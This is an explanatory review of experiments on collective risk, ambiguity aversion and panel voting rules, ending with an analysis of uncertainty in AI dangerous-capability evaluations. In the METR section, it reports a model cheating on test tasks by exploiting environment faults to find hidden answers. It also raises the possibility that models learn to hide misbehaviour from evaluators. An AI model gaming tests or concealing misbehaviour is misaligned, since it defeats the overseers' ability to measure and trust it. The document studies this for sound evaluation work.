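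The later deterioration is harder to justify. In this game, each extra unit of emissions does the same harm however much pollution has built up, so earlier pollution is no reason to stop being careful. Yet players emitted more as the stock of pollution grew. Calzolari and colleagues show that players could sensibly use the stock as a shared signal, cooperating while it stays on target and giving up once it has "gone too far". One player's restraint is wasted if the other three have given up. The evidence that players followed such a rule is only suggestive, because the stock and the number of rounds rise together. The researchers also acknowledge that only a minority may have followed it.

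Calzolari and colleagues' players all stayed until the game ended. The paper cites a 2016 experiment by Sherstyuk and colleagues that compared players who stayed throughout with overlapping generations of players who handed the game on. Cooperation was harder to sustain across generations. Each generation had less of the future at stake and was less sure what the others would do. The *d*/*r* calculation leaves out this uncertainty.

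In a companion experiment, Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari (2017), in *Climate change*, delayed the damage by two rounds instead of making it last. They raised the damage from 33.4 to 39.4 tokens per unit because the game might end before it arrived. Emissions averaged 7.9 units with the delay, compared with 9.4 among other participants whose emissions did immediate damage. As with lasting damage, emissions started low and then rose steadily, by about 0.09 units a round. A study that stopped after a few rounds would have greatly overstated how much delayed damage helps cooperation.

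### Losses that can strike again

Ghidoni and colleagues also ran a version with random accidents. Each player faced the same chance of losing 830 tokens in a round, and that chance rose by about one percentage point for every unit the group emitted. It was 12% if everyone emitted 3 units and 48% if everyone emitted 12. Players knew this rule and could see what everyone emitted. They emitted 8.5 units on average, slightly less than the 9.4 with certain damage, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two kinds of test the researchers used.

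In this experiment, the typical player emitted about 1.4 units more in the round after suffering an accident. Players had no reason in the game to do so, because an accident gave them no new information about the odds. Some seem to have treated it as a sign that the others were not cooperating, and retaliated, although they could have checked the emissions directly. Among players whose behaviour fitted a pattern of retaliation, 45% responded only to what others emitted, 30% only to their own accidents and 25% to both. Players who had made more mistakes in a quiz on the rules were more likely to react to accidents. The increase in emissions runs against the common view that only a major disaster will move governments to act. However, the accidents struck players separately, and a disaster that hit everybody at once might not provoke the same resentment.

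People facing a recurring danger alone seem to respond differently. *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard* (Royal, 2016) compared one-off insurance choices with repeated choices about an identical risk. Participants who had experienced more disasters were more likely to pay for protection. On average, they combined their experiences roughly as the rules of probability require, and with enough experience the typical estimate of the risk settled on its true value. But they gave too much weight to disasters that had cost them money, compared with those they had only observed.

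A bad outcome thus tells someone acting alone about the danger, while people in a group may take it as evidence about the other members. If the probability is unknown, they could take it as evidence of both, and neither experiment shows which interpretation would prevail.

Royal also found that people took more risks when they faced the hazard repeatedly than when they faced it once. This fits the prediction that people relax, but he attributes it at least partly to inertia, the tendency to repeat a previous choice. Someone who has learned to relax from a safe record should become careful again when the record ends, but someone acting from habit may not.

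A recurring danger should at least discourage waiting. Suppose a player with €40 can remove a danger completely by paying €20, and each unprotected round carries a 90% chance of losing everything. If disaster can strike only in the last round, the player keeps €20 whether he pays at the start or just before the end. If it can strike in each of two rounds, paying at the start leaves him €20, but waiting until the second leaves him an expected €2, because he has only a 10% chance of keeping his money through the first.

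*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) explores this logic in computer simulations. Simulated players, mostly in pairs, followed fixed rules for how much to contribute in each round, and higher-earning rules became more common over many generations. Each contribution lowered the chance of loss in that round and every later one. The researchers varied how steeply the chance fell, how much of a player's wealth a loss destroyed, and whether a loss could strike in every round, only the first, only the last, or one random round.

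Waiting worked well only when players knew when the danger would come and could remove it by reaching a threshold. If losses could recur or their timing was random, players using the successful rules contributed early. Repeated smaller losses add up, so players contributed even without the threat of total ruin. In some cases, a larger loss reduced contributions. When reducing the danger took a great deal of effort, doing so would have left players with little to protect, so they did better by living with more risk.

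These results describe which behaviour succeeds in the simulations, not how people behave. The simulated players cannot reason, and unsuccessful rules disappear over many generations, whereas a real society may get only one attempt. The simulations also vary when a loss can occur, which is different from hiding its probability.

Human players have shown little of this early caution. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) added repeated losses to the 90% version of the collective-risk game, played for pounds instead of euros. They ran three versions with 30 groups of six in each, 540 students in all. In two versions, groups had to reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the target by rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and every member of a group that was behind schedule lost money. The loss was always £1 in one version, and rose from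 £1 to £4, £8 and £16 in the other.

Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, since every pound also counted towards the £120. But only 9 of the 30 groups facing small losses avoided them all, as did only 12 of the 30 facing rising losses. Contributions rose before a deadline and fell after it. Groups facing these losses reached the final target about as often as groups that faced none, although with 30 groups per version, even success rates of 60% and 80% would not have differed significantly. In the version with rising losses, the four groups that suffered both of the largest losses all missed the target, so the penalties may have used up money they needed to recover.

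Milinski and Innocenti blame free riders for the groups' failures. Roughly 35% of players gave less than their £20 share, and adding repeated losses to the game hardly changed this proportion. A player's first contribution predicted the total fairly well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. More generous members usually made up the shortfall, but groups with many low contributors were more likely to fail. The researchers call the low contributors "extortioners", a stronger label than the data support. They applied it after the game to anyone who gave less than £20, including people who fell just short or trusted others to make up the difference. The experiment does show that most groups failed to avoid losses whose amounts and dates they knew in advance.

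## Joint decisions compared with individual ones

People may react to an unknown probability differently when they decide together, as members of a cabinet, board or review panel, than when they decide alone. In experiments, groups have sometimes avoided options with unknown probabilities about as much as individuals do, sometimes less, and occasionally more.

To find out whether deciding jointly changes ambiguity aversion, researchers have to compare individual and joint choices under both known and unknown odds. The known odds are needed because a group that avoids all gambles will also avoid ambiguous ones, and that is not evidence of ambiguity aversion.

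### Pairs who set a price

Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007), in *An examination of ambiguity aversion*, compared individual and joint decisions by 70 business students at two American universities. Each student first wrote down the most they would pay for each of six tickets that could win $100. The students then formed 35 random pairs, talked face to face and agreed on what each member would pay. Each member would win $100 if the ticket won, so the stakes per person stayed the same.

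Two of the tickets reproduced Ellsberg's bets, using bags of red and white balls instead of urns. Two others were bets on whether a pair of cities was more or less than 680 miles apart, one for cities in the United States and one for cities in China. The last two were bets on a men's baseball game and a women's soccer match. The researchers assumed that the Chinese cities and the soccer match would be less familiar to the students, and so more ambiguous.

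| Less ambiguous and more ambiguous ticket | Average prices alone | Average prices in pairs | Price gap alone | Price gap in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag with known mix, bag with unknown mix | $23.94, $11.21 | $20.27, $10.79 | $12.73 | $9.48 |
| American cities, Chinese cities | $31.23, $20.96 | $22.63, $11.58 | $10.27 | $11.05 |
| Baseball, soccer | $19.66, $13.23 | $19.23, $12.46 | $6.43 | $6.77 |

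Pairs offered less than individuals for every ticket. The agreed price was below the average of the two members' own prices in 125 of 210 cases and above it in only 52. But the extra discount for an unknown mix changed little. For the bag with the known mix, 23 pairs lowered the price and four raised it, compared with 18 and 11 for the unknown mix. Pairs were therefore more cautious than individuals about gambles in general, but their added caution was not specific to unknown odds.

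The students were not playing for real money. They all set their own prices before meeting their partners, so some of the fall may come from answering the same questions a second time.

### Averaging and persuasion

The agreed price did not always equal the average of the two members' prices. Keller and colleagues suggest that the member with the lower price had more influence on it.

Simple averaging can still make a group look ambiguity neutral to a researcher when most of its members are not. If the chance of losing 100 is either 2% or 18%, a maxmin chooser values the effort that halves it at 9, an ambiguity-neutral chooser at 5, and an optimist who considers only the better scenario at 1. A panel of these three that averages their values will pay up to 5, just as a neutral chooser would. A panel of two maxmin choosers and one neutral member would pay up to about 7.7. Averaging removes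 the extremes without changing the mean, so a group can move towards neutrality while staying as cautious as its members were on average.

Persuasion can move the average. In the two-bag problem, a neutral person has a good argument that the unknown bag is worth no less than the known one, because anyone who tosses a coin to choose a colour has an even chance of winning, whatever the mix. Keller and colleagues' pairs could have discovered this argument, but they still offered only about half as much for the unknown bag.

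Discussion may change attitudes to ambiguity only when people have a reason to argue. In *Ambiguity attitudes*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) had people choose between bets on ambiguous and unambiguous events, then talk with another participant. They published the work a year later as *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*. Most participants were ambiguity neutral from the start, and few were averse. Conversation alone had no effect. When participants could earn money by persuading their partner, neutral people persuaded others to become neutral, mostly those who had preferred ambiguity or had chosen inconsistently. Someone who stops preferring ambiguity becomes more cautious, so this kind of shift towards neutrality would not make a panel lax.

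*Collective choices under ambiguity* summarises an experiment by Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014) in which some participants decided alone, some decided individually after a group discussion, and the rest had to agree on a joint decision face to face. Both the groups and the people who decided individually after a discussion made more ambiguity-neutral choices than those who decided alone, so discussion was enough to produce the shift even when participants didn't have to agree. Ambiguity-averse participants also tended to become neutral after consulting their peers, so discussion may have removed some caution.

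Carbone, Georgalos and Infante (2019), in *Individual vs. Group Decision Making*, looked for such effects in a longer task. Players received 15 or 5 tokens in each of 15 rounds, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They chose how much to spend and saved the rest at 20% interest. Each extra token spent in a round earned less than the one before, and tokens left over at the end were worthless, so players did better by building up savings and then spending them. Some players knew that half the balls gave 15 tokens, and others did not know the mix. People played alone or in pairs, and the pairs exchanged messages and took turns making proposals.

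In the 2016 working-paper version, which covers 54 individuals and 58 pairs, individuals spent less when the odds were unknown. They had an average of 25.2 tokens available per round, compared with 23.6 when the odds were known. Pairs spent about the same in both cases (*p* = 0.98) and had slightly fewer tokens available on average when the odds were unknown. By saving more, individuals seem to have taken a precaution against low income that pairs did not.

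Under ambiguity, pairs came closer than individuals to the spending plan that the researchers calculated as best, but individuals came closer when the odds were known. The comparison is noisy because different people played each version and live draws gave them different incomes. Carbone and colleagues inferred attitudes to ambiguity only from spending, which also depends on how well people plan ahead.

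### Choosing for people who have no say

In these experiments, everyone affected by a joint decision took part in making it. Levati, Napel and Soraperra changed this in *Collective choices under ambiguity*, with 447 students in Jena. The students bet €20 on the colour of a ball. A clear urn gave a known 45% chance of drawing yellow, and an opaque urn held black and white balls in an unknown mix. The researchers counted students as ambiguity averse if they preferred yellow both to black and to white, even though at least one of those two colours must have had a chance of 50% or more.

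Each student chose once alone and once as a member of a group of three, without communicating. All members of a group received the same payoff. In some groups the majority decided. In others, the computer picked one member at random and applied that member's choices to everyone. In the rest, it picked two members. One chose between black and white, and the other chose between the first member's colour and yellow.

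| How the group decided | Averse only when choosing for the group | Averse only when choosing alone | Same attitude both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 13 | 13 | 111 |
| One random member | 21 | 12 | 109 |
| Two random members | 30 | 5 | 104 |

The table leaves out 29 students whose choices were inconsistent. Nearly four in five of the others had the same attitude both times. Majority voting made no overall difference, but students who might have to decide for someone who had no say became more averse. The evidence for this increase is strong with two delegates and weaker with one, where the difference is significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.12).

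Levati and colleagues attribute the shift to fear of blame. Losing at a known probability of 45% looks like bad luck, but betting on black looks reckless if the opaque urn turns out to hold almost no black balls. They cite earlier studies in which people avoided ambiguity more when peers were watching and less when nobody could judge them. However, the effect was no larger with a single delegate, who carries the most responsibility, than with two. The presence of somebody who has no say may matter more than how much power the chooser has.

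This caution also lowered the group's chance of winning by five percentage points, since a delegate who tossed a coin to choose between black and white, instead of choosing yellow, would have given the group a 50% chance.

A panel whose decision affects the public is in a similar position to these delegates, but its members may fear different kinds of blame, either for approving something that causes a disaster or for blocking something useful over a danger that nobody could demonstrate. Responsibility seems to have a different effect on attitudes to losses. Levati and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who chose for others as well as themselves became less *loss averse*, meaning that they gave less extra weight to a loss compared with an equal gain. Someone deciding for others about an ambiguous loss might feel both effects, and these experiments do not show which is stronger.

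### What the voting rule does

Levati and colleagues counted individual votes, not the decisions that the groups reached. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose five people must decide whether to stop a dangerous project, and each favours stopping with probability 60%, independently of the others. Under majority rule, the panel stops the project if at least three of them favour stopping, and the probability of this is

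10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

If any one member can stop the project, it goes ahead only when all five want it to. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the panel stops it 99% of the time. If all five must agree to stop the project, the chance that they stop it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The table gives the results for panels whose members are less or more inclined to stop.

| Chance that each member favours stopping | Majority decides | Any one member can stop | All must agree to stop |
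|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% | 17% |

In the middle row, the members' attitudes are the same and only the rule changes. The rule also determines how much a change in attitudes affects decisions. If an unknown probability makes members more cautious, raising each one's chance of voting to stop from 60% to 70%, a majority panel stops projects about 15 percentage points more often. The increase is less than one point on a panel where any member can stop the project, because that panel was already stopping almost everything. An observer who saw only the decisions might conclude that the unknown probability had a large effect on the first panel and none on the second.

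Requiring unanimity can therefore make a panel very cautious or very permissive, depending on what happens when its members disagree. The panel stops 99% of the time if all members must agree to go ahead, and 8% of the time if all must agree to stop.

These figures overstate the effect of the voting rule if members tend to vote alike, as people who have read the same evidence often do. If all five always voted the same way, every rule would stop the project 60% of the time. If they voted as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise, they would stop the project 64% of the time under majority rule, 79% if any one member could stop it, and 34% if all five had to agree to stop it.

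Older research on groups fits the arithmetic for majority rule, which exaggerates whichever way the members already lean. In the early 1960s, psychologists reported that groups took more risks than individuals, but others then found questions on which groups were more careful. Keller and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which groups rated bets more extremely than individuals did. A model in which the majority prevails predicted the ratings well. They also cite a 1996 study of ambiguous tax questions, in which groups favoured the client more than individuals did when individuals were likely to take the client's side, and less when individuals were unlikely to.

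In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effect of communication from that of combining people's choices by majority or unanimity. One of their tasks was the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries with known odds in which many people violate expected utility theory. Communication had almost no effect on this task, but combining the choices made groups deviate from expected utility more than individuals did.

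The closest evidence on ambiguity comes from *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment* (Brunette, Cabantous and Couture, 2015). Sixty students in Nancy made ten choices between a lottery with known odds and an ambiguous one, alone and in groups of three. Group members could not talk, but after each choice they saw what the others had picked. Half the students were in groups that decided by majority. The rest were in groups that needed unanimity and had up to five attempts to reach it. If they failed, that choice could not count towards their pay.

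People gave way when they had to agree. On one of the ambiguous choices, 70% of groups disagreed at the first attempt and only 10% at the fifth. The next table shows how often students chose the lottery with known odds. An ambiguity-neutral person would choose it about five times in ten.

| Group rule | Average choices of known odds, alone | Average choices of known odds, in the group |
|---|---|---|
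| Majority | 6.10 | 5.63 |
| Unanimity | 5.37 | 5.20 |

Both averages fell slightly, but neither change is statistically reliable. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that people tended to be more ambiguity averse in groups. That claim is based partly on the share of students classed as averse, which rose from 43.3% to 46.6%, a difference of two people. It is safer to conclude that the experiment detected no effect. The experiment also cannot show that majority rule makes people more averse than unanimity does, because the students assigned to majority groups already chose known odds more often when deciding alone.

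In a separate task with all odds known, students took significantly more risk under the unanimity rule than alone. An earlier experiment by Masclet and colleagues had found the reverse. When groups in that experiment could not agree, the computer picked one of the two options at random, whereas Brunette and colleagues replaced the disputed choice with another one. This difference may have changed how much members had to lose by refusing to agree, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

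Separating these mechanisms makes most of the conflicting results on ambiguity easier to understand. Keller and colleagues' pairs set a single price, and the warier partner seems to have pulled it down at every level of ambiguity. Charness and colleagues rewarded participants for persuading others, which favoured those with an argument for ambiguity neutrality. Levati and colleagues' delegates could be blamed for their decisions but could not discuss them with anyone. A real panel combines discussion, unequal influence, responsibility and a voting rule, so none of these results applies to one directly.

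### When everyone would suffer the same loss

Voting combines a group's opinions of a danger, but it cannot correct a bias that all the members share. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, report a possible bias of this kind. In Rome, 91 participants, mostly students, each had €20 and faced a 5% chance of losing all of it. They stated the most they would pay to remove this risk in two situations. In one, the computer made a separate draw for each person. In the other, a single draw decided whether everyone in the session lost their money or everyone kept it.

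The probability and the possible loss were the same in both situations, and payment protected only the person who paid. Participants had a reason to answer honestly, because the computer drew a random price and they bought protection at that price only if their offer was higher. On average, they offered €2.21 for protection against the separate draw and €1.92 for protection against the common one, 13% less. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and Manghi and Di Cagno call it the *shared burden effect*. Both averages are well above the expected loss of €1.

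Free riding cannot explain the effect, since nobody could benefit from another person's payment. The researchers suggest that sharing a danger comforts people and weakens their loss aversion, but in their data a person's loss aversion did not predict the size of the effect. Envy is another possible explanation. With separate draws, an unlucky person would probably watch most of the others keep their €20, and some participants may have paid extra to avoid that.

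Manghi and Di Cagno looked for the same pattern in real dangers by asking how much of an imaginary €100,000 people would pay to insure against a fatal illness or nuclear war. The averages were about €54,500 for the illness and €41,700 for nuclear war. This comparison is much weaker, because the two dangers differ in likelihood and in how much a payment could plausibly help, as well as in how many people they would affect.

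Participants in the main task knew the odds and chose individually, so the experiment tests neither ambiguity nor joint decisions. If the effect is real, though, it would lower the value that every member of a panel places on safety when the members would share the disaster with everyone else. If five members each valued safety 13% less, averaging their votes would not remove the reduction.

### Policymakers, urns and catastrophes

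Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, used Ellsberg's urns in an experiment at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries, including 43 climate negotiators, three of whom led their delegations. The others were mostly researchers or representatives of non-governmental organisations. Participants bet on the colour of a ball for a prize of €50, which the researchers paid to about one person in 50.

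Everyone compared Ellsberg's 50–50 urn with three others. One was his urn with the unknown mix. Another was all red or all black, depending on a fair coin toss. For the third, one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black.

The urn decided by a coin toss tests whether people avoid ambiguity because they cannot do the arithmetic. Its overall odds are even, like those of the 50–50 urn, so a person who dislikes it is probably having trouble combining two stages of chance. Berger and Bosetti found that the policymakers were generally ambiguity averse, and that difficulty with such problems did not necessarily explain this. Participants' country of origin and skill with numbers affected how they treated the coin-toss urn, but not unknown odds. The policymakers were also averse to the urn with the conflicting experts. A sample of 189 students in Milan showed broadly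 similar preferences.

Berger and Bosetti's experiment with policymakers counters one objection to the laboratory evidence, that experienced people used to uncertain forecasts would not behave like undergraduates. But each policymaker chose alone, for a small gain, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that relatively little evidence links choices about urns to behaviour elsewhere. They add that people may treat ambiguity differently in a field where they feel competent, which could make negotiators more willing to accept ambiguity in climate policy than in bets on urns.

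Unlike these bets, a decision about catastrophe usually concerns an unlikely loss, which could change the result. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann found that most individuals were not averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely. *Risk and ambiguous choices* (Aggarwal, Damodaran and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at Indian universities that included both gains and losses. Each participant made 12 choices alone and 12 as a member of a group. Preferring ambiguity was the dominant pattern in both settings, but the strength of attitudes to gains and losses differed widely between individual and group choices. A panel's caution about winning €20 is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a small chance of disaster.

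The coin-toss argument also fails for a catastrophe. Someone betting on an urn can toss a coin to choose a colour, which protects him against an unfavourable mix, but a panel cannot choose to bet on the disaster. If discussion makes groups neutral about urns because somebody points out this argument, it may not make them neutral about a catastrophe.

Urn experiments usually present a known chance alongside an unknown one. Keller and colleagues cite work by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky in which ambiguity aversion disappeared when people evaluated a single gamble on its own. A panel that receives a vague estimate of one danger, and no precise estimate of another, may show little of the aversion that urn experiments were designed to measure.

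## What makes a dangerous-capability estimate uncertain

In the experiments described so far, the organisers knew the danger because they set it, and they chose how much to tell the players. People deciding what to do about a new AI model have to rely instead on a *dangerous-capability estimate*, a statement, based on tests or expert judgement, of how far the model could help cause severe harm. A *reviewer* is a person or panel that uses such an estimate to decide on release, safeguards or further testing. Many developers tie these decisions to a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards.

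Suppose testers have a model attempt a simulated attack several times. They choose the model's instructions, tools and computing budget, and decide what counts as success. Someone then has to judge what success in the simulation implies for a real attack, how often people would attempt one, and how much damage it would do. Each step adds uncertainty, only some of which can be measured statistically.

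| Step | Source of doubt | Known error rate or ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Few attempts | Known error rate, if the attempts are independent |
| Setting the conditions | Prompts, tools, computing budget | Ambiguity, though the score is often a lower bound |
| Scoring | What counts as a success | Known error rate under each rule, ambiguity about the right rule |
| Moving to the real task | Differences between test and reality | Trials with people can measure part of it, and the rest is ambiguity |
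| Moving to the probability of harm | Attackers, defences, damage | Mostly ambiguity |

### Few attempts

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

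AISI gave no margin of error for this result, but a standard formula (Wilson's interval) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for the true success rate. If testers repeated the ten attempts many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table shows intervals calculated the same way for other results.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
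|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | 11% to 60% |
| 6 successes in 10 attempts | 31% to 83% |
| 30 successes in 100 attempts | 22% to 40% |
| 0 successes in 10 attempts | 0% to 26% |
| 0 successes in 60 attempts | 0% to 5% |
| 0 successes in 300 attempts | 0% to 1% |

The rows without a success use a simpler calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper end of the interval:

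*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a 5% success rate, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. In five tries, the chance is 44% at a success rate of 11% and 99% at a rate of 60%. But if defenders notice the first failure, the attacker may not get another try.

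Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same attack, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur more than a third of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

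All these intervals assume independent attempts, and each describes the success rate on one test. Ten attempts on one simulated network are weak evidence of how a model would do on other networks. The original Mythos Preview failed the second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in a part that involved ordinary office computers. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Further attempts that failed at the same point would have narrowed the interval without showing whether the model could attack those systems.

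Testers can learn more from a few attempts by recording partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A reviewer who saw only the number of complete attacks would not know how far Opus 4.6 got.

### Prompts, tools and effort

A model's success rate also depends on how hard testers try to draw out the capability, which evaluators call *elicitation*. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in AISI's later results, older models levelled off early, while the newest kept improving steeply past one million tokens.

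The interval of 11% to 60% therefore applies only to a model with that budget and those tools. Neither the interval nor more attempts under the same conditions would show what a richer or more skilful attacker could do with the same model.

Small improvements in the reliability of each step compound over a long task. If each of the 32 steps in an attack succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed 27% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed 52% of the time. A slightly better tool or instruction could therefore nearly double the overall success rate.

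*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several ways a test can miss part of what a model can do. Testers may allow less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in wording can also alter the results considerably, which makes it hard to compare models or repeat a test. A capability score is therefore often a lower bound. The size of the shortfall is ambiguous, because nobody knows all the prompts and tools that people will later try, or the odds that one of them will work.

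However, if a test is easier than the real task, a score that understates what the model could do in the test can still overstate what it could do outside it. A lower bound on test performance therefore can't be treated as a lower bound on real harm.

### Choosing what counts as success

How a test is scored can change an estimate more than sampling does. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

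METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids, for example to find a hidden answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
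|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of working time. The standard rule's interval includes neither of the other two estimates, because it reflects uncertainty from the limited data under that rule, not from the choice of rule. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. Any value above 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

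None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could, or that finding a shortcut is just as good. If the concern is a model breaking out of restrictions, finding the shortcut may itself be the relevant skill. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring problem depends partly on the test conditions.

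METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest capability threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer could therefore accept the conclusion without a usable number, but would have to trust evidence that METR had not produced.

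Outside tests before release cannot distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, so even a result showing less misbehaviour would be hard to interpret. METR found the model's fairly overt misbehaviour reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

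### From the test to the real task

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In biology, the gap between a model's performance on tests and on real tasks depends partly on the person using it. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model *uplift*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gave novices large uplift on computer-based tasks. Access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with LLMs scored 28% on average, compared with 5% for those with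 only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of physical laboratory work, which gave a different result. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading LLMs without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

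The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but the interval is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. Two more successes among the people with LLMs would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the chance of finding a significant difference would have been only about 36%.

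Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-culture task, 69% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the LLM group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (*p* = 0.025). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

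Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In this model, the probability that LLMs help was 85.5%. The analysis uses more of the data, but they chose it after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks. It also rests on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

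The laboratory and computer-based studies are compatible. They used different tasks and participants, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much performance drops in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, and that some manual skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

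The trial is also a limited guide to real danger. Its organisers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or work in a team. Participants used models from mid-2025, older than those that AISI and METR tested in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The interval up to 2.62 describes uncertainty about the uplift from the mid-2025 models when used by people with four hours of training, and does not cover later models.

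### From capability to the chance of harm

Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one, what would stop them and how much damage they would do. Data on these are scarce, so analysts often use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for asking experts for numerical estimates (unrelated to the elicitation of a model's abilities).

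In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the basic formula for each of nine kinds of cyberattack is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and €50,000 of damage per success, cause an expected €2 million of damage a year. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the total would rise about fivefold, to €10 million. Errors multiply in the same way. If the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the total could be anywhere from €125,000 to €32 million. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but an expert who overestimates one factor may well overestimate the others. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the numbers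 in each simulated calculation from the same expert.

The experts estimated how each factor would change if a model could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. For each case, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says a formula that calculates risk directly from capabilities would be desirable, but it uses experts' judgement as an intermediate step.

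Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, but others still seemed sure of themselves.

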